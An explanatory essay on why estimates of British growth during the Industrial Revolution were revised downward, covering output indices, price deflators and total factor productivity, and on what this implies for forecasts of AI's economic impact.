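# Slow measured growth in the British Industrial Revolution and what it implies for AI

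## What the comparison claims and the terms needed to judge it

The Industrial Revolution was Britain's shift from hand production to mechanised industry, and most accounts place its core between about 1760 and 1830. Economic historians' estimates since the 1980s show that the British economy as a whole grew slowly in those years, and writers on artificial intelligence now use this result for different purposes. Will Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, makes the simplest version of the comparison. In the strongest years of British growth, real GDP (the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, adjusted for price changes) rose by 2.3% a year. US GDP rose by an average of 2.2% a year from 2000 to 2025.

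Those strong British years came late, in the middle of the nineteenth century. Rinehart identifies them as the time when Charles Dickens and Karl Marx were writing in London. The inventions are much older. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, which let one worker spin several threads at once, dates from the 1760s. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a water-powered spinning machine, and James Watt patented the separate condenser, which sharply reduced the coal a steam engine burned. Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined features of the jenny and the water frame. Henry Cort patented puddling, a way of making wrought iron with coal instead of charcoal, in 1784, and Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785. Even within one industry, the machines arrived unevenly. Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) recounts that the jenny made yarn cheaper, which raised the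 demand for hand-loom weavers and their wages, and that mechanised weaving later ruined them.

Growth during the decades of invention was much lower than Rinehart's figure. The economist Tyler Cowen's *The economic impact of AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) gives about 0.6% a year for 1760–1780, compared with about 2.4% for 1831–1873.

### Total output, output per person and doubling times

All of these rates describe total GDP, which can grow simply because a country has more people. Growth in GDP per person is roughly total GDP growth minus population growth. Matt Clancy's *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (2026) puts UK growth per person at about 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913. From Poverty to Progress' *How the Railroad Transformed Britain and Enabled Global Economic Growth*, a blog essay that uses the Maddison Project's historical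 income estimates, gives about 0.5% between 1650 and 1830 and 1.2–1.4% after 1830. The periods do not match exactly, but both sources suggest that roughly half of Britain's mid-century GDP growth only kept pace with population. The US figure includes population growth too. Rinehart's comparison therefore concerns how fast the two economies grew, not how fast their inhabitants got richer.

Doubling times make growth rates this small easier to picture. A quantity that grows at a constant annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or roughly 70 divided by the rate in per cent. The last column below shows the result of growth at each rate over the seventy years from 1760 to 1830.

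| Growth per year | Time to double | Increase over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | about 230 years | 23% |
| 1% | about 70 years | 100% |
| 2% | about 35 years | 300% |

If average income grew 0.3% a year, someone born in 1760 who lived to seventy would have seen it rise by less than a quarter, and a few bad harvests could have hidden most of that gain. At 2% a year, it would have quadrupled over the same lifetime. US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, so Americans have long been used to a pace that no one in eighteenth-century Britain had experienced.

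The British rates look fast compared with earlier growth. Clancy's figure for 1252–1652 is 0.07% a year, at which income per person takes about a thousand years to double. Cowen argues that a rate of 2.4% is revolutionary only if it lasts. Leam (2026), in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, reports three scenarios from the AI company Anthropic, in which GDP grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year and so doubles in about 29, 13 or 5 years.

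### Productivity and the two kinds of technology

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour of work. It usually moves with GDP per person, but if people work longer hours, output per person may rise while output per hour stays the same. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), a paper from a US technology-policy think tank, puts British labour productivity growth below 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830, rising to around 0.8% by 1860.

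Workers can produce more because they have more equipment or because they and their equipment work to better effect. Economists separate these by growth accounting, which divides the growth of output into the contributions of each input and a remainder. The remainder is total factor productivity, or TFP:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

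Where the records allow, historians also subtract a term for land. Suppose that output grows by 2% a year, capital by 2% and hours of work by 1%, and that owners of capital receive 40% of national income. Capital then contributes 0.8 percentage points (40% of 2), labour contributes 0.6 (60% of 1), and TFP growth is the remaining 0.6. Labour productivity grows by 1%. TFP comes closest to what people usually mean by technical progress, but because it is a remainder, it includes any errors in the figures for output, capital or labour.

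Economists call a technology general-purpose if it improves over time, is used in many industries and leads to further inventions. Kishtainy contrasts such technologies with a better bread oven, which makes only bakers more productive. Steam, electricity and computing qualify, and Kishtainy thinks AI probably does too.

Transformative AI is a more demanding concept, meaning AI whose effects on society are at least comparable to those of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel (2023) makes a similar distinction in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, arguing that AI is already emerging as a general-purpose technology and could also become a revolutionary one. The definition of transformative AI uses the Industrial Revolution as a benchmark. If income per person grew by only about half a per cent a year while Britain was industrialising, AI could meet the definition without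 producing a single year of remarkable growth. Evidence against explosive growth therefore need not count against the claim that AI will be transformative.

### Three inferences from the British case

Diane Coyle (2025), in *Measuring AI's economic impact*, draws the most cautious of the usual conclusions, that weak statistics do not rule out a transformation. She writes that steam and electricity took decades to register in official figures, and that the income gains economists eventually measured were surprisingly modest, yet it would be absurd to deny that both technologies were transformative. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose own estimates did much to establish that British growth was slow, gives a reason to agree. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts 2021) argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method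 of invention" rather than rapid productivity growth in the short run. If he is right, growth rates from the early decades are a poor guide to the changes under way.

The British case is a reason not to dismiss AI because of today's weak productivity figures. However, it doesn't justify expecting a great deal from AI, since a technology that never amounts to much would also produce weak figures.

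A bolder inference is that AI's effects will take decades because steam's did. The economist Robin Hanson argues this in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias that uses GPT to mean general-purpose technology. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports a similar argument by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who point out that steam took nearly fifty years to show up in US productivity statistics. Crafts (2004) estimated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830.

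A long lag in one century does not by itself produce a long lag in another, so the inference needs a mechanism. Kishtainy's is reorganisation. Employers had to move workers into factories to use steam, rebuild production lines to use electricity, and reshape their offices to use computing. Cowen adds that each step depends on others. A profitable steel factory may need a railway nearby, and the railway needs people to agree on gauges and equipment. He concludes that advanced AI will probably raise annual US growth by a quarter to half of a percentage point, which he calls a guess.

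Yet the same history contains evidence against expecting a delay of decades. Crafts found a substantial lag for steam and electricity but a shorter one for information and communications technology. Kishtainy thinks it "overly optimistic" to expect an immediate payoff from a new technology, but still expects AI to affect productivity sooner than its predecessors did. If societies now absorb general-purpose technologies faster, steam is the worst guide of the three to how long AI will take.

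Others think AI is too different for the comparison to hold. Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the MIT Sloan School of Management, argued in a report for Google that generative AI will have its effects sooner than steam or electrification did. According to The Decoder's *Mastering human-AI interaction poised to become a critical job skill across professions*, he argues that the digital infrastructure already exists, users need no special computer skills, and productivity gains appear within weeks. Somebody had to build, transport, install and supply coal to each steam engine, whereas a supplier can offer an improved AI model to every customer at once. McAfee wrote the report while he was a visiting fellow at Google, which sells generative AI, and he worked closely with the company's experts, according to Google's *A new report explores the economic impact of generative AI*.

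Others in the industry go further. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence to be ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Stephen Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, concedes that the productivity statistics show almost nothing so far, but expects this to change within five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers. He too has an interest in the answer, because he has spent a decade building an AI company.

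McAfee's reasons mostly concern how quickly people can start using AI, whereas Kishtainy and Cowen focus on what has to change afterwards, so both sides could be right. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives an example from computing. Each of us has about 100 million times more transistors on the desk than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because the tasks that computers don't perform limit the overall gain. The two sides also disagree less about the size of AI's effect on growth than about its timing. The Decoder's account of McAfee's report includes a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add 0.4 percentage points a year to US growth over a decade, which falls within Cowen's range.

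### Four reasons why totals can be low

Whether any of these inferences holds depends on why the British totals were low. There are four candidate reasons, and more than one may be at work:

- Aggregation: a few small industries grow fast, and the national average combines them with a much larger remainder that hardly grows.
- Offset: another force, such as population growth, war or a run of poor harvests, cancels part of the gain.
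- Delay: the technology exists, but most of its economic effect comes later, after it has improved and users have reorganised around it.
- Mismeasurement: the gain occurs, and the statistics fail to record it.

National productivity growth can be accurately measured and still be slow while one industry improves quickly. Suppose an industry makes up 5% of the economy and its productivity grows by 5% a year, while productivity everywhere else grows by 0.1%. National productivity then grows by about 0.35% a year, even though the industry's productivity doubles every fourteen years. The national rate will rise if the industry's share of the economy grows or its methods spread, so for AI we need to know how much of the economy makes serious use of it.

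Offsets, meaning separate problems that hold growth down while a technology raises it, carry over least well to AI. The ITIF paper points to repeated bad harvests and the debts Britain was still paying after the Napoleonic Wars. If these held growth down, the totals understate what mechanisation did for Britain, which would have been poorer without it. But AI arrives in economies with different problems, so anyone who uses an offset to explain weak growth today has to name a current one and show its size.

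A forecast that AI's effects will take decades relies on the delay seen with steam, which is evidence about AI only to the extent that the same causes apply. The delay may be quite relevant to software if steam came late because employers had to redesign their workplaces, but it has little relevance if the reason was that early engines burned too much coal.

If mismeasurement explains the slow measured growth, the gains had already occurred but went unrecorded. British growth was then faster than the estimates show, and the case is not a precedent for slow growth. Under the other three explanations, aggregation, offset and delay, the low total is correct and Britain had not yet become much richer.

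Coyle's argument relies on both delay and mismeasurement. She holds that steam took decades to register and that conventional metrics failed to reflect its impact. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, show how easily the two are confused. They imagine input-output tables, which trace what industries buy from one another, for the early steam age. Such tables would have shown rising quantities of steam engines and cotton but no sign of the factory system. Detecting that would have required counting factories and urban textile workers. The tables miss a change in how people work, but not necessarily any output. To show that Britain's measured growth was too low, a historian has to find goods, or improvements in goods, that the output estimates left out.

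## Why estimates of British output growth were revised down

Nobody alive in 1760 or 1830 knew how fast the British economy was growing, because nobody compiled national accounts. A few individuals had tried to add up the nation's income, starting with Gregory King in the late seventeenth century, but the government collected figures mainly to raise taxes. Historians worked out the growth rates much later from records left by tax collectors, customs officers, farmers and census takers. Contemporaries had to judge the economy without these estimates. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, points out that Adam Smith thought Britain was following a path the Netherlands had already taken. Thomas Malthus published his argument that population tends to outrun the food supply in 1798, just as it was ceasing to apply to Britain.

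The records are uneven. Excise duties on goods such as beer, soap, candles and paper left records of the quantities taxed, and customs officers recorded imports and exports. The census began in 1801 but recorded occupations reasonably well only from 1841, according to Harley's *Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, a review essay on the book that founded this line of research. The income tax, which gives the best evidence on profits and rents, ran from 1799 to 1815 and again from 1842. Historians therefore have neither income tax assessments nor reliable counts of occupations for the quarter-century in between, when factories were spreading.

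Historians can turn such material into a growth rate in two ways. They can average the growth in physical output across industries, giving larger industries more weight, or they can add up incomes in the money of the time and use a price index to remove the effect of changing prices. The early estimates used flawed weights in the first method and a flawed price index in the second.

### The industries Hoffmann could not measure

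The German economist Walther Hoffmann compiled an index of British industrial production in the 1930s, and an English edition appeared in 1955. The index does not measure GDP. According to GESIS, a German archive that holds his data, he drew on statistical abstracts and scholarly publications and made estimates where no census of production existed. He estimated that industrial output grew by nearly 4% a year between 1780 and 1801 and by nearly 3% a year over the following thirty years.

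His index is a weighted average:

Index = sum over industries of (share of industrial value added in a base year × output relative to that base year)

Value added is what an industry sells minus the materials it buys, which avoids counting cotton yarn twice, once as yarn and again as cloth. In *A Plea for Errors*, Feinstein and Thomas (2001) reconstruct how Hoffmann handled industries for which he had no output figures. On his weights for 1783, the industries he could measure made up 56.4% of the total. Some of those series started after 1780, so for that year he could measure only 43.3%. He scaled up the weights of the measured industries to total 100%, so coal, which had 6% of industrial value added, counted for 13.9% of the index in 1780 (6 ÷ 0.433).

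Scaling up the measured industries to represent all of industry assumes that glass, pottery, clothing and the other missing trades grew as fast as the measured average. That average included cotton and iron, which were growing much faster than anything else. Scaling up raised the implied weight of each from about 6% of industry to about 12%. *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982) identified the problem independently.

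A simplified calculation shows how much the weights matter. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output rose by about 2,200%, or 7.2% a year, and iron output rose by about 350%, or 3.4% a year. Suppose everything else grew by 1% a year.

- With weights of 6% each, industry grows by (0.06 × 7.2) + (0.06 × 3.4) + (0.88 × 1) = 1.5% a year.
- With weights of 12% each, it grows by (0.12 × 7.2) + (0.12 × 3.4) + (0.76 × 1) = 2.0% a year.

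Measured industrial output rises by 95% over the forty-five years with the first set of weights and by 144% with the second, even though every mill and furnace produces the same amount in both cases.

The revised estimates left cotton and iron at their own shares of industry and scaled up only the weights of the other measured industries to cover the missing trades. The assumption was that the missing trades grew like wool, leather and beer. This is more plausible than Hoffmann's assumption, since hardly any other trade had changed the way cotton spinning had. But nobody had measured the missing trades, and Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson later attacked the assumption on those grounds.

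Weights also go out of date. Cotton became cheaper as its output grew, so its share of the value of production rose much less than its share of the volume. An index that keeps the old weights ignores this fall in price. Harley found this fault in a textile index that appears to use the industry shares of 1801. By 1841 cotton made up about three-quarters of that index but produced only about 40% of the value added. In the example above, fixing the weights in 1770 and adding up the levels of output, as Hoffmann's formula does, would give growth of 2.5% and 3.4% a year instead of 1.5% and 2.0%. Hoffmann limited this effect by changing his base year from 1783 to 1812 and then to 1850.

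The starting weights are also uncertain. Harley cites an estimate of industrial output for 1783 by a contemporary, David MacPherson. It excludes building, food and drink, and puts cotton at just under 2% of the total and iron at 23%. Those shares are very different from 6% each, but in the example they produce growth of 1.7%, because the larger weight on iron makes up for the smaller one on cotton.

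### Deane and Cole's price index

In *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962), Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole extended measurement from industry to the whole economy. They concluded that after about 1785 output per head grew at more than three times its average rate earlier in the eighteenth century. This fitted the traditional idea of an industrial revolution very well.

Deane and Cole's eighteenth-century index combined five series: agriculture, export industries, home industries, rent and services, and government. Little of it measured output directly. As Harley explains, population estimates supplied the main trend for farming and services, which together made up nearly three-quarters of the index in 1700. For home industries they used excise records, and for the larger export industries they used the sum of imports and exports. The index grows faster in the 1740s because population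 growth sped up, and again in the 1780s and 1790s because foreign trade did. Wars and the growth of the colonies can also cause a trade boom, so the second acceleration is weak evidence of better machinery.

A separate chapter of the same book, on the leading industries, contained figures that were hard to reconcile with its index of manufacturing. Textile output rose by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while the index more than doubled. Textiles included cotton, the fastest-growing industry in the country, so it is difficult to see which other industries could have raised the average so much. Harley regrets that Deane and Cole did not try to reconcile the two sets of figures.

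For the nineteenth century, Deane and Cole added up incomes. They estimated wages from the censuses and property income from the income tax, and divided the total by a price index. Real growth is roughly the growth of money income minus the growth of prices, so an error in measured price growth produces an error of about the same size in real growth. Deane and Cole put national income at £232 million in 1801 and £340 million in 1831, an increase of 1.3% a year. Prices fell over the period, so real growth was faster than that. If prices fell by 1% a year, real growth was 2.3% and output took about thirty years to double, but if they fell by 2% a year, real growth was 3.3% and output doubled in about twenty-one years.

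Deane and Cole deflated incomes in trade, domestic service, housing and the professions with a single index of commodity prices, compiled by Rousseaux. But a housemaid's wage does not necessarily fall when wheat or calico becomes cheaper. Crafts showed that the method gave commerce an implausibly high rate of growth. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2019), Crafts still attributes Deane and Cole's great overestimate of early nineteenth-century growth to their choice of price index.

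Price comparisons can go wrong even for a single product. The economic historian McCloskey compared a piece of cotton cloth that sold for 70 or 80 shillings in the 1780s with one sold for about 5 shillings in the 1850s. Harley objected that the earlier piece seems to have been a fancy muslin and the later one an ordinary calico. Muslin took four times as long to weave and had always cost several times as much, so part of the apparent fall in price came from comparing different cloths.

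### The estimates in order

Harley's own indices of industrial production, published in 1982, grew about a third more slowly than the existing ones. Crafts's *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985) then revised the whole of national output. He replaced the price index and reworked both services and agriculture. Deane and Cole had assumed that each person went on eating the same amount of corn, whatever happened to incomes and prices. Crafts treated food as something people buy more of when they get richer and less of when it gets dearer:

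Growth of food demand = population growth + (0.7 × growth of income per head) − (0.8 × growth of food's relative price)

If population grows by 1% a year, income per head by 0.3%, and the price of food relative to other goods by 0.5%, demand for food grows by about 0.8% a year. Deane and Cole's assumption would give 1%. A second method, which divided farm incomes by an index of farm prices, provided a check on the results.

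Crafts and Harley then combined and restated their work in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992). They argued that growth was slow before about 1830 and that only a few industries changed their technology quickly, a position that became known as the Crafts-Harley view. They agreed that British growth between 1750 and 1850 was unlike anything before it, but rejected the idea that manufacturing innovations had made growth leap within one generation.

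Their figures cover only a handful of years, with growth rates calculated between them. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry and van Leeuwen, 2010) provided the first estimates for every year, and Broadberry and several co-authors published a book-length version in 2015.

| Estimate | Years | Industry | GDP | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 1780–1801 | 3.2–4.4 | – | – |
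| | 1801–1831 | 2.2–3.3 | – | – |
| Deane and Cole | 1760–1831 | over 3.3 (1770–1840) | about 2 | 0.9 |
| Harley (1982) | 1770–1815 | 1.5–1.7 | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| | 1815–1841 | 2.9–3.3 | 2.2 | 0.86 |
| Crafts (1985) | 1780–1801 | 2.1 | 1.32 | 0.35 |
| | 1801–1831 | 3.0 | 1.97 | 0.52 |
| Crafts and Harley | 1760–1780 | 1.29 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| | 1780–1801 | 1.96 | 1.38 | 0.41 |
| | 1801–1830 | 2.78 | 1.90 | 0.47 |
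| Broadberry and van Leeuwen | 1760–1780 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| | 1780–1801 | 2.18 | 1.54 | 0.56 |
| | 1801–1830 | 2.59 | 1.69 | 0.25 |

All rates are percentages a year. Hoffmann's rates are the ranges within which Feinstein and Thomas think the true value of his index probably lies. Deane and Cole's rates follow from the total increases that Wrigley and Harley report, and Deane and Cole's industrial rate is for manufacturing. For Crafts and Harley, growth in GDP per person is GDP growth minus population growth.

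The revisions cut growth most in the periods when the older estimates had shown a take-off. Wrigley calculates that output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831 on Deane and Cole's figures and by 29% on those in Crafts's book, although the period rates he quotes from Crafts compound to nearer 26%. The Crafts-Harley rates and the annual series both give about 25% for 1760–1830. Cowen's figure of 0.6% a year for 1760–1780, quoted in the previous section, matches the Crafts-Harley rate for total GDP. In the Crafts-Harley estimates, population grew almost as fast as GDP in those years, so output per head barely rose.

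Slower growth also implies that the British economy was larger before industrialization than earlier estimates suggested, because estimates of its size in the mid-nineteenth century have hardly changed since 1962. Wrigley calculates that output in 1760 must have been about 60% larger than Deane and Cole supposed. Harley's index likewise implies that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century was nearly twice as high as historians had thought.

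For Wrigley, the revision means that the growth to be explained began earlier, since much of Britain's lead over its neighbours predated the spinning jenny and Watt's steam engine. By 1800 only about 40% of employed Englishmen worked in agriculture, compared with 65–80% on most of the Continent. The revision lowers estimated growth during the decades of invention because it attributes more growth to earlier generations.

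### How little of the economy the machines had reached

The corrected weights show that cotton and iron were too small for their fast growth to add much to British GDP growth. Cotton's 6% weight in the example was its share of industry, and industry produced only about a third of GDP. Broadberry and van Leeuwen put industry's share at 38.6% in 1759 and 31.9% in 1801. Cotton therefore made up about 2% of the economy. Its growth of 7.2% a year added about 0.15 percentage points to GDP growth, and iron, with the same share and a growth rate of 3.4%, added about 0.07. Even if new technology accounted for all the growth in both industries, it would have raised national growth by only about a fifth of a percentage point.

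According to Harley, cotton, iron and steam still made up less than a quarter of British manufacturing in the 1840s. Most manufacturers worked in the older textiles or in trades such as milling, baking, brewing and leather. Textiles as a whole grew more slowly than cotton because the older branches were in relative decline, and cotton probably grew partly by displacing wool and linen.

The other sectors also grew, but more slowly than industry. In the annual series for 1801–1830, industry grew by 2.59% a year, services by 1.79% and agriculture by 0.45%. Weighted by the sectors' shares in 1801, these rates average about 1.6%, close to the published 1.69% for GDP. Population grew by 1.43% a year, so output per person grew by about 0.25% a year. Total output grew more slowly than industrial output because it includes the slower-growing sectors. The slow growth of output per person also reflects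 one of the fastest population increases in British history, which counts among the offsets.

If cotton had produced 6% of GDP instead of 2%, the same growth of 7.2% a year would have contributed over 0.4 percentage points to annual GDP growth. So national growth could accelerate after 1800 even if cotton grew no faster, as long as demand kept up and cotton's price did not fall so far that its share of the economy stopped rising.

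Output growth is also only a rough guide to where technology was changing. In the annual series, mining and building both grew faster than manufacturing as a whole between 1700 and 1870, though much of the work in them still relied on picks, shovels and muscle. An industry can expand quickly by hiring more people, or improve its methods without expanding much. The British totals show that fast-growing industries were a small part of the economy, but not that technical change was confined to them.

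### How far to trust the revised figures

Feinstein and Thomas asked whether the gap between Hoffmann's estimates and those of his critics was larger than the errors in the data. They judged how far each component of Hoffmann's index might be wrong and combined the errors by the usual statistical rules. They assigned a margin of 10% either way to figures for cotton, beer and tobacco, which came from customs and excise records, 25% to iron and wool, and 50% to industries with little or no information. The margins on the weights were mostly larger, but these errors partly cancel, because giving one industry too large a share leaves too small a share for the rest.

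The result for 1780–1801 was a 95% range of 3.2–4.4% a year. When Feinstein and Thomas gave the missing industries the growth rate of industry without cotton, iron and steel, as Harley had proposed, the range fell to 1.2–2.5%. The two ranges do not overlap, so with their preferred margins of error the correction is larger than the likely errors. They found that the difference would no longer be statistically significant if every margin were 50% wider. They thought margins that wide were too pessimistic, but the margins are matters of judgement.

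The revised growth rates may be too low, especially after 1801, because the revised indices leave out clothing, which was also the largest industry missing from Hoffmann's index. Feinstein and Thomas write in a note that they believe clothing clearly grew faster than industry as a whole. Cheap cotton cloth gave tailors and dressmakers much more to sew, so the omission may hide one of the ways mechanised spinning affected the rest of the economy.

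The revised estimates disagree most about agriculture. Broadberry and van Leeuwen estimated farm output from farm accounts and probate inventories (lists of a dead person's goods), rather than inferring it from what people could afford to eat. For crops, they multiplied the sown area by the yield, then subtracted seed and the grain that working animals ate. For livestock, they multiplied the number of animals by the share that produced milk, meat or wool and by the yield per animal. Wheat yields net of seed rose from 14.4 bushels an acre in the first decade of the eighteenth century to 19.4 a hundred years later.

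Over 1700–1830 the two methods give almost the same growth in farm output, 0.68% a year for Crafts and Harley and 0.73% for Broadberry and van Leeuwen, but they differ widely over shorter periods. Crafts and Harley estimate that farm output grew by 0.13% a year in 1760–1780 and 1.18% in 1801–1830. Broadberry and van Leeuwen's annual series gives 0.74% and 0.45%, so growth slows between the two periods instead of speeding up. Agriculture produced between a fifth and a third of GDP in these years, so differences this large noticeably affect estimates of total growth. The long-run agreement therefore does little to help date an acceleration to a particular decade.

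Services made up 35–40% of the economy, and historians have measured them least. Deane and Cole assumed that commerce grew with industry in the eighteenth century, while Crafts assumed that it grew with national income between 1801 and 1831. Broadberry and van Leeuwen improved on this by collecting separate series for transport, distribution and finance. But they still assumed that domestic and personal services grew in line with population, and they used population to fill gaps in the housing figures. Measured output per person in domestic service therefore cannot rise, even if actual output per person did. Their estimate of total services grows by 1.79% a year in 1801–1830 and the Crafts-Harley estimate by 1.68%, but the two are close partly because they share assumptions.

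Estimates of GDP in money terms are no more certain. Broadberry and van Leeuwen put GDP in 1801 at £348 million, 50% more than Deane and Cole's £232 million, but the two estimates for 1841 differ by only 5%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the economy at the start of the period, which is also when the revised growth rates differ from the older ones.

The annual series changes the timing of growth more than its amount. In the Crafts-Harley figures, output per person grows slightly faster after 1801 than in the two decades before. In the annual series, it grows by 0.56% a year in 1780–1801, slows to 0.25% in 1801–1830, then rises to 1.22% in 1830–1870. Some of the slowdown depends on the choice of years, since a bad harvest or a trade slump at either end of a short period can distort the measured growth rate. When Broadberry and van Leeuwen compare ten-year averages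 instead of single years, growth after 1801 is 0.42%, still below the 0.56% before it. Crafts accepts the finding and notes that total output in the 2015 version grows even more slowly in 1801–1830 than he and Harley had estimated.

Both methods therefore date the clear acceleration in income per person to after 1830, some sixty years after Arkwright's patent. They are not fully independent, because Broadberry and van Leeuwen reused many of Crafts and Harley's industrial series and nearly all of their industry weights. A mistake in those would affect both results. A better test needs evidence from outside the output figures, such as payments to workers and to owners of land and capital. In *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution*, Antràs and Voth (2000) used such payments to estimate productivity and also found slow growth.

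## What productivity, prices and wages say about the slow-growth estimates

Britain's workforce and its stock of machines and buildings both grew after 1760, so output growth overstates how much the country's methods improved. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is what remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour, was much slower.

Crafts supplies the figures for 1800–1830 in his growth accounts of 2019. Output grew by 1.62% a year, the capital stock by 1.59% and hours worked by 1.33%. He gives capital a weight of 40% and labour a weight of 60%:

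TFP growth = 1.62 − (0.40 × 1.59) − (0.60 × 1.33) = 0.19% a year

Nearly nine-tenths of the growth therefore came from extra capital and labour. With productivity growing at 0.19% a year, the same workers with the same equipment would have produced only about 6% more in 1830 than in 1800. Workers' schooling hardly changed in these years, and allowing for it lowers the estimate only to 0.18%.

### How the productivity estimates fell

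Charles Feinstein made the first TFP estimates for the period in 1981, using Deane and Cole's output figures. He found growth of 0.2% a year in 1760–1800 and 1.3% in 1801–1830. Crafts and Harley's output figures reduced these rates to 0.1% and 0.35%. Lower output growth, 1.9% a year instead of 2.7%, accounts for 0.8 percentage points of the reduction for 1801–1830. Faster capital growth, 1.7% instead of 1.4% with a weight of one half, accounts for the other 0.15.

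The revision also changed when productivity appeared to grow fastest. In Feinstein's figures, growth was fastest in 1801–1830 and then slowed to 0.8%. In Crafts's 2019 estimates, TFP growth rose from 0.19% in 1800–1830 to 0.46% in 1830–1856 and 1.34% in 1856–1873. The new machines seem to have raised productivity growth within about a generation on Feinstein's figures, but only after more than two generations on Crafts's.

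Part of the downward revision came from a change in the choice of inputs rather than from better data. In his 1985 book, Crafts treated land as a separate input and estimated TFP growth at 0.7% for 1801–1831. Crafts and Harley, whose estimate was 0.35%, left land out and gave its weight to capital. Capital was growing faster than land, so they subtracted more input growth from output growth. When Antràs and Voth put land back into the Crafts-Harley figures, they got 0.50% for 1801–1831 and 0.19% for the preceding period. The choice of inputs therefore explains 0.15 percentage points of the drop from 0.7% to 0.35%.

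### Checking the estimates against wages, rents and profits

These calculations all start from an output series, so they cannot show whether it is right. Antràs and Voth instead measured productivity from wages, profits, rents and prices. If a mill produces more yarn with the same workers and machines, the gain may go to the workers as higher wages, the owner as higher profits or the landlord as higher rent. If competition forces the mill to cut its prices instead, everyone's income buys more. So when productivity rises across the whole economy, wages, profits and rents together must rise faster than the prices of what people buy.

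The method follows from an accounting identity. The value of output equals what producers pay for capital, labour and land, and each payment is a price multiplied by a quantity. Output growth is therefore the growth of those prices plus the growth of those quantities, with each input weighted by its share of income. Subtracting the growth of the quantities leaves TFP growth on one side of the equation and the growth of the prices on the other:

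TFP growth = (capital's share × growth of the real return on capital) + (labour's share × growth of real wages) + (land's share × growth of real rents)

Antràs and Voth took wages from a series by Feinstein that covers manual workers in 24 occupations or industries, which employed four in five Britons in 1851. They took rents from Gregory Clark's figures for land that charities owned. They adjusted both for inflation with Feinstein's index of consumer prices.

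They had no ready-made series for the return on capital, so they estimated what it would cost to hire a machine or building for a year. The hirer has to cover the interest on its price and the wear on it, minus inflation:

Real return on capital = relative price of capital goods × (interest rate − inflation + depreciation)

Their interest rate was the yield on Consols, the main British government bond. Private borrowers paid higher rates than the government, but this affects the result only if the gap changed.

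With weights of 35% for capital, 50% for labour and 15% for land, the calculation for 1801–1831 is:

TFP growth = (0.35 × 0.83) + (0.50 × 0.34) + (0.15 × 0.20) = 0.49% a year

For 1770–1801 the result is 0.12%, because the return on capital fell while wages and rents rose slowly. Both rates are close to the Crafts-Harley figures with land included. The match is worse after 1830, when the payments give 0.56% and Crafts's book gives 1.0%. The payments are therefore better evidence for slow growth before 1830 than for a sharp acceleration afterwards.

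| TFP growth, % a year | Before about 1800 | About 1800–1830 | About 1830–1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein (1981) | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Crafts (1985) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Crafts and Harley, without land | 0.1 | 0.35 | – |
| Crafts and Harley, with land | 0.19 | 0.50 | – |
| Crafts (2019) | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Antràs and Voth | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The first column starts in 1760, except for Antràs and Voth, who start in 1770. The first figure for Crafts (2019) is the average of his rates for 1760–1780 and 1780–1800, and his last period ends in 1856.

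### How much the price-based result can bear

Antràs and Voth give no formal margins of error. They replaced their ingredients one at a time to see how far the answer moved:

| Change | 1770–1801 | 1801–1831 |
|---|---|---|
| None (preferred estimate) | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Capital and labour only, half each | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Labour's share raised to 70% | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| A rival series for rents | 0.15 | 0.73 |
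| Charities' returns instead of Consol yields | −0.31 | 1.05 |
| Share prices instead of Consol yields | −0.31 | 0.58 |
| Wholesale instead of consumer prices | −0.70 | 1.66 |

Every version gives slow or negative growth before 1801. The growth estimate for the second period is much less certain than Antràs and Voth suggest. Using charities' returns doubles their estimate, and using wholesale prices raises it above Feinstein's original 1.3%. Antràs and Voth reasonably distrust the wholesale index because it is more volatile and they had only ten-year averages for it. But Deane and Cole's mistake was also a poor choice of price index, so it is worrying that the estimate depends so much on that choice.

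Much of it comes from where the periods divide. Wholesale prices peaked around 1800, about 20% higher than consumer prices did, and then fell more steeply. Using wholesale prices lowers real wages at the end of the first period and raises their growth in the second. Over the full sixty-one years these errors largely cancel. The preferred estimates average 0.30% a year, and the alternatives run from 0.13% to 0.46%. Feinstein's original rates, recalculated with the same three inputs, average almost 0.9%. The payments are therefore good evidence that productivity grew slowly between 1770 and 1831, but weak evidence about how much its growth sped up after 1801.

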